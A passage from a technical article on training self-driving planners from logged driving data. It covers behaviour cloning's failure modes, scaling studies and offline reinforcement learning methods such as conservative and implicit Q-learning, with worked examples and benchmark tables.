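Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The copy drives, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the algorithm adds these answers to the data and retrains the copy. They tested it on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. More laps by the human expert did not improve ordinary cloning, because the laps were all alike and none included a recovery from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off.

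DAgger cannot be run on fixed logs, because the planner cannot drive during training and nobody can ask the recorded driver what to do half a metre closer to the kerb. A simulator could let the planner drive, and a scripted driver could supply the answers, but the planner would then learn to drive like the script. Even when an expert is available, the advice does not always help, since knowing how to recover is useless if the first mistake is a collision. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case DAgger cannot improve on cloning.

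### Causal confusion and the car that never restarts

A cloned network learns which inputs go together with an action, whether or not they caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera whose view includes a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian. Such a network scores well on held-out logs, but on the road it may fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has begun braking.

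Past actions can play the part of the brake light. A driver who brakes for three seconds in every thirty changes action twice in 300 steps, so the rule "repeat the last action" is right 99.3% of the time. A car that follows the rule never starts to brake. This creates a difficulty for partially observable driving, because the short history that reveals a neighbour's drift can also reveal what the ego vehicle was just doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison of two otherwise identical networks in the video game GTA V, one of which received the car's past positions:

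| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Adding history improved the planner's predictions but made its driving worse. Collision counts varied so much between runs that the difference in collisions would be weak evidence by itself, but the other measures also indicate worse driving.

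To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset with which it drives best. The search requires either querying an expert or running test drives, so logs alone are again not enough. A developer can hide the ego vehicle's past from the network and keep that of its neighbours, but the network can still infer a good deal from the current speed.

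Codevilla and colleagues found that including the car's current speed among the network's inputs can be enough to cause the "inertia problem." A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces about 300 recorded steps of standing still and only one of pulling away. The network learns that a stationary car stays stationary, so once the car stops for any reason, it stays stopped. A longer history of speeds can make this worse, because several zeros in a row predict another zero even better than one does.

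As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use evidence of movement in the scene. Success in an unfamiliar town and weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

### Cloning in 2019

Codevilla and colleagues tested their improved network in the CARLA simulator. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision:

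| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Moderate | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The network had learned to follow roads, but other road users were its main difficulty. More data did not solve this. Of the networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the 10-hour ones did best in most conditions, and failures from inertia became more common as the data grew. All the data came from one scripted driver in a town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra 90 hours were mostly repetition. The script also braked only for visible pedestrians, from 15 metres away, so the data contained no examples of slowing down for a hidden one.

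Chance in training also affected how the networks drove. Two networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. One used more throttle and hit other vehicles more often, while the other stopped repeatedly and ran out of time. A developer who trains only one network therefore cannot tell how much of its caution came from the drivers in the logs and how much came from chance.

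### The case for more data and better models

Researchers have since trained on much larger and more varied datasets. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles in several cities. They trained 84 networks of up to 118 million parameters to predict the next 11 seconds of motion for eight road users at once, then briefly adapted a series of them to plan for the ego vehicle.

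Prediction error fell as computing power grew, roughly following a power law. The fitted curves suggest that the best use of ten times the computing power is a network about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as much data. In closed-loop tests, where the planner's actions determined what it met next, failures fell along a similar curve. This is the strongest evidence that imitation improves with scale. The movements of other road users also provide useful training data. Ten miles of this observed driving were worth two or three miles by the company's own drivers.

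However, these tests counted as failures both collisions and progress well above or below the human driver's. A planner that crept past the parked van where the human had not could fail for being too careful. The failure curve therefore shows planners driving more like people, but does not show separately how often they crash. The planner also sampled 128 trajectories and chose the one closest on average to the others, with an adjustable bonus for progress. If 100 samples keep speed and 28 brake for a possible cut-in, the car keeps its speed.

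Better models have helped as well. A diffusion planner starts from random noise and refines it, step by step, into a trajectory. It can propose passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, where a network trained on squared error might average the two. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) introduced one called Diffusion Planner. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) presents a successor that improves the step from proposed to executed trajectories. On nuPlan, its scores compare as follows with those of PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner that simulates several candidate paths and picks the best:

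| Planner | Ordinary scenes, reacting traffic | Hard scenes, reacting traffic | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 84.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.4 | 69.2 | 81.6 |
| ExecDiffuser | 87.1 | 74.6 | 85.6 |

ExecDiffuser leads on average but trails the hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, in both of these tests with reacting traffic. The benchmark may favour PDM-Closed, since hand-written planners lost points when *nuPlan-R* (2025) changed how the simulated traffic reacts. On InterPlan, a benchmark full of difficult interactions, ExecDiffuser scored 38.35, which is well above Diffusion Planner's 24.71 but still low. Progress is quick, but negotiating with other road users remains a weakness.

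### The reply: danger stays rare

An event that happens once in a million miles would occur about six times in Waymo's 5.6 million miles. Each 30-second segment yields about nine training examples, so such events would supply about 50 of the 541 million examples unless the developers deliberately selected them. Ten times the data would include about 500 such examples, but they would still make up one in ten million and carry the same weight in the average loss. Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that uneventful behaviour such as driving straight dominates their data. The curve that best fits their results also includes a constant that scale does not remove, though they suspect that limits of the dataset and inputs explain much of it.

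Lu and colleagues measured how cloning copes with danger. They used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and a classifier that estimated how likely each ten-second scene was to end in a collision or near miss. A test run failed if the car hit something or left the road. They compared cloning with BC-SAC, which adds reinforcement learning in simulation and penalises the car for coming within about a metre of another vehicle or the road edge:

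| Method | Training scenes | Failures, all scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Progress relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | All | 4.35% | 9.74% | 99% |
| Cloning | Hardest 10% | 3.64% | 5.79% | 98% |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.35% | 3.72% | 95% |
| BC-SAC | Hardest 10% | 2.81% | 2.59% | 88% |

Cloning failed more than twice as often in the hardest scenes as overall. Training on harder scenes, still without any reward, removed about 40% of those failures, which supports the case for better data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a similar finding, that adding rare scenarios helps more than adding random ones. But the penalty helped more, and with it failures were barely more common in the hardest scenes than in the rest. The safest version also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, which may explain part of its advantage. The tests used log replay,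 in which other road users repeat their recorded motion, and in 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures the researchers examined, one of those road users ran into the ego vehicle.

These results date from 2022 and come from a dataset about one-fiftieth the size of the later one, so they do not show how much of the gap would remain at Waymo's present scale. Developers have still continued to supplement imitation with other methods. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro report in *CIMRL* (2024) that cloned planners can struggle in safety-critical situations because data on those situations are scarce. Their system uses a cloned network to propose trajectories and reinforcement learning to choose between them.

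*CLEAR* (2026) first clones expert driving, then learns by trial and error from 100 million samples in the CARLA simulator. It outperforms all earlier methods on a benchmark of long routes but has not yet been transferred to real roads. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its planner on logged scenes using a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Adding simulated situations outside the logs' distribution raised its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark of short plans, to 95.3 and gave it the best results on HUGSIM. Both systems learn ordinary driving skill by imitation, and much of their further improvement comes from experience not recorded from human drivers.

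## Learning from logged rewards without overrating untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning can improve on the recorded drivers only if it does not overrate actions they never took. The methods below guard against this in different ways, and the choice of method affects how cautiously the planner drives.

### How Q-learning comes to prefer its own mistakes

Q-learning trains a network $Q_\theta$ to be consistent from one step to the next. For each logged transition $(s,a,s',r)$ it computes a target from the reward and the best value available in the next situation,

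$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\hat\theta}(s',a'),$$

and adjusts $\theta$ to shrink $(y-Q_\theta(s,a))^2$. Here $\hat\theta$ is a slowly updated copy of the weights. The logged action $a$ has a recorded outcome, but the maximum covers every action in the next situation. For actions that no driver took there, the network extrapolates from other situations.

Even if these guesses are right on average, they lead to overestimates because the target uses the highest one. Suppose every action is worth 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then 0.85 on average. The highest of 91, the number of steering and acceleration combinations in the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, is about 2.5. The target carries this excess back to the previous situation, then to the one before that. If taking the maximum adds 0.1 at every step,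 the total excess grows to $0.1\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 9.9 for $\gamma=0.99$.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would try the overrated action, earn a poor reward and lower the estimate. It can't do this with a fixed dataset. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain this limitation and report that the problem can persist even with a million samples.

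Actions that appear only once or twice in the logs can also be overrated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses a single decision in which each recorded reward is the action's true value plus random noise. Suppose braking is worth 1 and has 400 recorded examples, while ten other actions are worth 0 and have one example each. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each of the ten has a 16% chance of a recorded reward higher than braking's average. There is an 82% chance that at least one of them does, so a planner that picks the action with the highest average reward will usually pick one worth 0.

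### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training loss. Kumar and colleagues start from a distribution $\mu$ of actions that the planner might be tempted to take. The penalty lowers the values of those actions and raises the values of the logged ones:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

Here $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives the share of each action in the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The most tempting actions are those with the highest estimates. CQL therefore chooses the $\mu$ that maximises the expected value plus the entropy $-\sum_a\mu\log\mu$, which keeps $\mu$ from putting all its weight on one action. The solution is

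$$\mu(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log\mu(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')$. Substituting this into the entropy cancels the expected value and leaves only the logarithm of the sum. The full training loss is then

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

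The logarithm of the sum smoothly approximates the maximum, so the penalty is small only if the logged actions have the highest values.

As an example, suppose the network values braking at 1, keeping speed at 1 and swerving at 3, and every logged driver in this situation braked. With $\alpha=1$, the penalty is

$$\log(e^1+e^1+e^3)-1\approx3.24-1=2.24$$

Its slope with respect to each value is the action's share in $\mu$ minus its share in the data, and training moves the value in the opposite direction:

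| Action | Value | Share in $\mu$ | Share in data | Slope | Value after one update | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 11% | 100% | −0.89 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| Keep speed | 1 | 11% | 0% | +0.11 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Swerve | 3 | 79% | 0% | +0.79 | 2.21 | 1.28 |

The last two columns use a step size of 1 and a target of 1 for braking. The penalty lowers the value of swerving the most, and after three updates braking has the highest value.

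The calculation would be the same if swerving really were worth 3, say because only a swerve could avoid an obstacle. If every logged driver had kept speed and the network valued hard braking at 3 because a child had stepped out, the penalty would again be 2.24, and it would lower the value of braking most. CQL penalises unfamiliar actions whether or not they are safe, and the higher the network's estimate for an unlogged action, the more strongly CQL lowers it. If the logs contain no emergency braking, a CQL planner may learn to keep its speed in an emergency.

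Actions that are rare in the logs lose value too. If the network could store each value separately, training would settle at

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

An action with a 5% share in $\mu$ and a 1% share in the data therefore has its estimated value lowered by $4\alpha$. A developer can reduce this penalty by adding staged or simulated examples of emergency braking, or by sampling the recorded ones more often in training.

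CQL applies its penalty only in situations from the logs, so it discourages unfamiliar actions at a familiar junction but does not make the planner slow down at an unfamiliar junction.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the policy is no higher than its true value. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the network may still overrate individual ones. The proof also assumes that the data contain every action in every logged situation, and it does not fully cover deep networks. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, CQL's estimates were 7 to 43 points below the returns that the policy earned. Estimates from a simpler version that does not raise the values of logged actions were 23 to 157 points too low. Levine and colleagues describe this tendency as excessive underestimation.

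Too strong a penalty can also prevent useful learning. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL performed worse on two simulated robots as the share of random actions in the data grew. In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026) weaken the penalty for actions close to the data. They train a separate network to score from 0 to 1 how closely an action resembles the logged ones, and reduce $\alpha$ as the score rises. Braking slightly harder than the drivers did would then receive a weaker penalty than an emergency stop unlike anything in the logs. The method did well on standard robot-control tasks, but they did not test it on driving.

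### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating untried actions during training. In place of the maximum, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use a second network $V(s)$, which they fit only to the values of logged actions. It minimises a lopsided squared error,

$$L_2^\tau(u)=|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

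With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best one. Suppose nine drivers in ten keep their speed, which is worth 1, and one brakes, which is worth 3. The average is 1.2, while $\tau=0.9$ gives 2 and $\tau=0.99$ gives 2.83. If only one driver in 1,000 brakes, $\tau=0.9$ gives just 1.02, so earlier steps receive almost no credit for leading to a situation where braking is possible. Raising $\tau$ further can reduce performance. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high setting lowered the method's total score by 16.2%.

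The $Q$ network then learns to predict the target $r+\gamma V(s')$ with ordinary squared error, which averages over the outcomes that followed an action. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two steps separate because an asymmetric error on the whole target would overrate actions that were followed by good luck, such as a merging van happening to give way.

Finally, a policy network learns to copy the logged actions, each weighted by $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. With $\beta=1$, braking in the example counts $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much as keeping speed, and its share rises from 10% to 45%. If only one driver in 1,000 brakes, its share rises to just 0.7%. Implicit Q-learning doesn't lower the estimated value of emergency braking as CQL does, but it cannot learn to brake hard from logs in which nobody does.

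Another family of methods keeps the policy close to that of the logged drivers. Zhou and colleagues give the general form as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two policies. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. This is the same weighting as in implicit Q-learning, so an action that nobody took again gets no weight. TD3-BC, a widely used member of this family, simply adds a behaviour-cloning term to the policy's training. All these methods hold the planner close to the drivers' bad habits as well as their good ones.

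### Subtracting the uncertainty

A planner can also estimate how uncertain each value is and subtract that uncertainty. With an ensemble, the usual form is a lower confidence bound, the mean of the networks' estimates minus a multiple $\kappa$ of their standard deviation:

$$Q_{\mathrm{LCB}}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\kappa\,\sigma_Q(s,a)$$

In the street scene, keeping speed had a mean of 5 and a spread of 0.5, while creeping past the van had a mean of 6 and a spread of 3. The planner creeps past only if $\kappa$ is below 0.4, so making it more pessimistic by raising $\kappa$ can make it drive faster.

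The bound also works only if the networks' estimates differ where they are wrong, and networks with the same design and dataset can make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues tested a related rule that takes the lowest estimate in the ensemble. On one dataset for the hopping robot, the lowest of two estimates was 3.7 million points too high and the lowest of twenty was still 24,000 points too high, while CQL's estimate was 43 points too low.

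Pessimistic value iteration puts the same idea on firmer ground. Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step $H$, with rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{\max\big\{\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a]-\Gamma_h(s,a),\,0\big\},\;H-h+1\Big\}$$

$$\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a)$$

The hats mark estimates from the data, and $\Gamma_h$ is the amount subtracted for uncertainty. The outer limits keep each value between 0 and the maximum total reward possible over the remaining steps.

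In the simplest version, $\Gamma_h$ is roughly $H/\sqrt{n}$ for an action with $n$ recorded examples. With $H = 90$ steps, the deduction is about 0.9 points for an action recorded 10,000 times and 45 points for one recorded four times. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a tighter version that replaces $H$ with the standard deviation of the outcome, so an action with predictable results needs fewer examples to keep the deduction small.

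The guarantee is that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s)\;\le\;2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The sum covers only the situations and actions of the best policy, so the logs need to contain good driving but not every kind of bad driving. If the best policy creeps past the van and the logs contain four examples of that, this one step adds 90 points to the bound. The whole drive could earn at most 90 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

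The deduction must also, with high probability, be at least as large as the estimation error for every situation, action and step, which is hard to achieve in driving. Jin and colleagues construct a deduction that provably meets this condition for models that are linear in known features, but there is no such proof for the spread of a neural ensemble.

The other condition is that outcomes depend only on the recorded situation and action. Suppose drivers keep their speed at a crossing only after making eye contact with the pedestrian, and the log doesn't record eye contact. The log will then contain thousands of safe passes without slowing. Because keeping speed is so common, the deduction for it is tiny, and the planner learns that keeping speed is safe whether or not the pedestrian has seen the car.

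Steier advises developers to estimate how well the data cover the intended policy before deploying it, and to hold it back if coverage is poor.

### CQL on recorded Waymo traffic

The most striking result for CQL in driving comes from Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, which compares it with three cloned planners. All of them learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with about 200,000 scenes of nine seconds each, and then drove in 1,000 unseen scenes in simulation:

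| Planner | Success | Collision | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one flat list of inputs | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Cloning, inputs grouped by type | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| Cloning, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| CQL, same transformer design | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% |

The gap in collisions between the last two rows is far too large to be explained by a chance selection of test scenes, but the baselines are weak. Lu and colleagues' cloned planner hit something or left the road in 4.35% of its scenes, about the same rate as CQL here. The two tests used different data, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a clone that crashes in almost a third of nine-second scenes is much worse than the best that imitation can do. Guillen-Perez trained the clones to minimise squared error, which averages over different manoeuvres, and reports that the transformer overfitted its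 training data.

The planners also received ten waypoints from the path that the human driver later took. A deployed planner would know its route but not the exact path to take past each obstacle. If the waypoints were evenly spaced in time, they also showed where the driver slowed down. The transformer clone had the same waypoints, so this input alone does not explain CQL's lead. But CQL was also rewarded for speed along that path and penalized for straying from it.

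The reward did not penalise collisions directly. Its safety term applied only when the car would reach a vehicle ahead within 2.5 seconds, so it did not cover pedestrians or crossing traffic. With a discount factor of 0.95 and ten steps a second, a penalty three seconds away counted for only 21% of its full value. CQL may therefore have reduced collisions mainly by learning to return to the path rather than by recognising danger early. In the two scenes the paper shows in detail, the clone became unstable on a straight road and drove in circles in dense traffic.

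Another 41.5% of CQL's drives ended in neither success nor a crash, and some of those cars may have been too slow. CQL reached the goal in 53.2% of drives, slightly below its success rate, so some drives must have counted as successes without reaching the goal.

The collision rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In the same author's study of rare moments, CQL with equal weights crashed in 16.0% of 1,000 Waymo scenes, four times the rate here. Both studies are by one independent researcher and report a single collision rate per planner, without the spread between training runs. Guo and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 4.1% study to "the Waymo team".

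### DiDrive

DiDrive, whose reward function gave so little weight to collisions, combines several of these remedies. Guo and colleagues first train a diffusion model to generate actions like those in the data. They then estimate a weight for each logged action,

$$w^*(s,a)=\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)}$$

where $d^*$ and $d^{\mathcal{D}}$ are how often the improved policy and the data, respectively, contain that action in that situation. The weight is large if the action is worth more than the average for its situation. A further network learns from these weights to steer the diffusion model towards better actions, using only logged examples. Clipping and averaging over training steps limit the disruption from rare −100 penalties. On the road, the model proposes 32 actions and the planner takes the one with the highest average value across an ensemble.

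Guo and colleagues say that this last step filters out low-confidence candidates, but their formula takes a plain average with no penalty for disagreement. The method tends to avoid unfamiliar actions because its diffusion model seldom generates them.

The training data were 1.1 million steps from one simulated town in CARLA, 80% from an expert policy and 20% from random exploration. The tests ran 100 drives per setting in that town and in an unseen one. With 60 other vehicles, the results were:

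| Method | Success, training town | Distance | Success, new town | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 85% | 254 m | 81% | 283 m |
| Diffusion-QL (diffusion model guided by values) | 77% | 222 m | 66% | 199 m |
| CQL | 74% | 245 m | 70% | 145 m |
| TD3-BC | 72% | 238 m | 35% | 251 m |
| Implicit Q-learning | 33% | 237 m | 58% | 264 m |

DiDrive came first in all six combinations of town and traffic. It succeeded in 87% of the 600 drives, against 80% for CQL, a difference that chance in the test drives would rarely produce. Its 8-point lead over Diffusion-QL in the training town could be chance, since each setting had only 100 drives. Most of the gain came from how DiDrive weights and selects actions. Without these steps, success in the training town's densest traffic fell from 85% to 44%, whereas removing the parts that highlight nearby hazards lowered it only to 78%.

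Success meant going 1,000 steps without colliding or leaving the road, regardless of distance, so even a car that never moved would have succeeded. The success rate therefore does not reflect that CQL drove 100 metres less in the new town than in the familiar one. Guo and colleagues attribute the shorter distance to CQL's conservatism, but its penalty does not respond to unfamiliar places, so the network may instead have generalised badly.

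DiDrive itself was not very cautious. In the densest traffic, it spent 30% of its time less than 2.5 seconds from a collision if vehicles kept their current speeds, and it crashed in 13% of drives. All the tests were in simulation. Generating actions over 15 rounds of denoising may also be too slow for a car's computer.

### Choosing a better driver to stay close to

Logs that include crashes help a planner learn what to avoid, but a method that stays close to the logged policy will also copy the driving that led to the crashes. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) instead keep the planner close to a human driver. They collected their data by running imitation planners with added noise in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders camera images from recorded drives.

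For each simulated situation, the method finds the two nearest points on the path that the human drove in the original recording. It blends the human's trajectories from those points and uses whichever of 4,096 standard trajectories is closest to the blend as the pseudo-expert's action. This gives a car that has drifted towards the kerb an example of how to return. Training raises the probability of actions with above-average value and, with a weight of 0.1, the probability of the pseudo-expert's action.

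The tests used 137 ordinary scenes and 20 staged hazards, such as a vehicle cutting across the car's path:

| Planner | Collisions, ordinary | Route completed, ordinary | Collisions, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (imitation) | 61.3% | 57.4% | 83.0% |
| VADv2 (imitation) | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| VADv2 copying the pseudo-expert only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL, close to the logged policy | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
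| Offline RL, close to the pseudo-expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| The same, with random driving in the data | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

Copying the pseudo-expert without reinforcement learning reduced staged collisions from 65.9% to 38.2%, which was most of the total reduction. Adding reinforcement learning lowered them further to 29.9%, but its main benefit was getting the car much further along its route. The car still crashed in half of the ordinary scenes.

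The planner that stayed close to the logged policy had the fewest collisions in staged scenes, but it was not cautious. It crashed in 69.3% of ordinary scenes while completing only 16% of the route.

Removing the pseudo-expert term raised the rate of staged collisions to 87.3%, because the planner could then exploit overrated actions. Increasing the term's weight from 0.1 to 1 also raised the rate, to 48.8%, probably because the pseudo-expert follows the path a human took in the original traffic, which doesn't show how to avoid a vehicle the simulator has added.

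The mix of training data also had a large effect. The planners in the last two rows of the table differ only in their training data, yet one tends to stop for hazards and the other tends to keep going. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that when the data include random swerves, driving straight on looks good by comparison, so the network learns to value it highly. Data from a more consistent planner, they suggest, link the ordinary action of driving on with the crashes that followed, so the network learns to stop.

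A larger collision penalty did not reliably produce caution either. In a separate comparison, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 for crashing or leaving the road or route reduced route completion from 46.5% to 34.5%, while staged collisions rose from 28.1% to 37.2%. Part of that rise may be chance, since there were only 20 staged scenarios, but the planner certainly became slower and showed no improvement in safety.

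## Handling reactions of other road users that the logs do not show

A log shows what the driver behind did after the recorded car waited, but not what that driver would have done if the car had merged. Keeping a planner close to recorded actions does not solve this problem, because a manoeuvre that is common in the logs can still be wrong for what the other driver is about to do. Developers can restrict the planner to combinations of manoeuvre and reaction that occur in the logs, or train it in a simulator where the other cars react.

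### Common manoeuvres in rare combinations

Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, restrict the combinations. During offline training, the planner proposes a trajectory $\hat e$ to replace the recorded trajectory $e$ in a scene $s$, while the recorded motion $o$ of the other road users stays the same. The new pair may be rare even if each half of it is ordinary. Selim and colleagues measure the support lost in the swap by comparing probabilities $p$ in the data, and they split the loss in two:

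$$\log\frac{p(e,o\mid s)}{p(\hat e,o\mid s)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(e\mid s)}{p(\hat e\mid s)}}_{\text{ego shift }\Delta_E}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(o\mid s,e)}{p(o\mid s,\hat e)}}_{\text{interaction shift }\Delta_I}$$

Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP) penalises both the ego shift and the interaction distribution shift, or "interaction shift". The ego shift is large if drivers seldom made the proposed manoeuvre. The interaction shift is large if other road users seldom moved in the recorded way when drivers made that manoeuvre.

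Suppose that drivers at a merge wait and merge equally often, and that the car behind accelerated in 90% of the waits and 10% of the merges. In one recording, the driver waited and the car behind accelerated, but the planner proposes merging. The ego shift is $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, so a method that checks only the ego vehicle's actions would not flag the merge. The interaction shift is $\ln(0.9/0.1)=\ln 9\approx2.2$, because merging in front of an accelerating car is nine times rarer in the logs than waiting for one.

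### Two classifiers instead of a traffic model

Estimating these probabilities directly is impractical, because $o$ describes the motion of up to 48 road users over 3.2 seconds. ICDP instead trains two classifiers. The ego classifier learns to tell recorded trajectories from the planner's proposals. The joint classifier has the same task but also receives the recorded motion of the other road users. With equal numbers of recorded and proposed examples, the ideal outputs, before conversion to probabilities, are

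$$g_E=\log\frac{p(e\mid s)}{\nu(e\mid s)},\qquad g_J=\log\frac{p(e,o\mid s)}{\nu(e\mid s)\,p(o\mid s)}$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of the planner's proposals. Subtracting $g_E$ from $g_J$ removes $\nu$ and leaves $\log\,[\,p(o\mid s,e)/p(o\mid s)\,]$. The interaction shift is this difference for the recorded trajectory minus the same difference for the proposed one.

In the merge example, the car behind accelerates in half of all recordings. If the planner currently proposes merging 80% of the time, the ideal outputs are:

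| | Wait, car behind accelerates | Merge, car behind accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Joint classifier $g_J$ | $\ln\frac{0.45}{0.2\times0.5}=1.50$ | $\ln\frac{0.05}{0.8\times0.5}=-2.08$ |
| Ego classifier $g_E$ | $\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}=0.92$ | $\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8}=-0.47$ |
| $g_J-g_E$ | 0.59 | −1.61 |

The gap between 0.59 and −1.61 is 2.2, as before. It would be the same if the planner proposed merging 30% of the time, as long as both classifiers train on the same proposals. Real classifiers only approximate these values.

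### The training objective and its effect on caution

The planner is a diffusion model that first learns by cloning. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[Q_{\mathrm{LCB}}(s,\hat e)-\lambda_E C_E-\lambda_I\max(\Delta_I-\epsilon_I,\,0)\Big]-\lambda_{\mathrm{BC}}L_{\mathrm{BC}}$$

The first term is a lower confidence bound on the value, computed from five value networks. $C_E$ penalises ego shift, $\epsilon_I$ is the interaction shift that the developer tolerates, and $L_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the cloning loss. Selim and colleagues set the weights $\lambda_E$, $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{BC}}$ to 0.3, 1 and 1. The classifiers are used only in training, so on the road the planner needs no information about what others will do next.

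The interaction penalty does not inherently favour waiting. If the recorded driver merged and the car behind held back, a proposal to wait also has an interaction shift of 2.2. The planner also has to choose without knowing how the other car will react. Averaged over all recordings of this merge, with no tolerance, the penalty is about 0.99 for both merging and waiting, so it does not affect the choice between them.

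However, it can favour a manoeuvre that suits both reactions. If a few drivers eased off beside the gap, and the car behind accelerated in half of those cases, the average penalty for easing off is only about 0.53. This is a useful kind of caution, but the ego penalty discourages it if few drivers eased off.

### ICDP in tests

Selim and colleagues trained ICDP on about 745,000 transitions from the nuPlan logs. They compared it with cloning and with unconstrained offline reinforcement learning, using the same network design and data. The nuPlan simulator can replay the recorded traffic or let the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. Scores are out of 100, with the standard deviation across ten snapshots of training:

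| Test scenes | Traffic | Cloning | Offline RL, unconstrained | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | Replayed | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 89.4 ± 1.7 | 91.3 ± 1.9 |
| Val14 | Reacting | 82.4 ± 1.1 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 2.0 |
| Test14-Hard | Replayed | 78.4 ± 0.7 | 78.8 ± 0.8 | 78.3 ± 1.0 |
| Test14-Hard | Reacting | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 70.1 ± 1.1 | 72.9 ± 2.0 |
| Test14-Random | Replayed | 92.0 ± 0.6 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 93.3 ± 0.9 |
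| Test14-Random | Reacting | 82.7 ± 0.5 | 83.0 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 1.2 |

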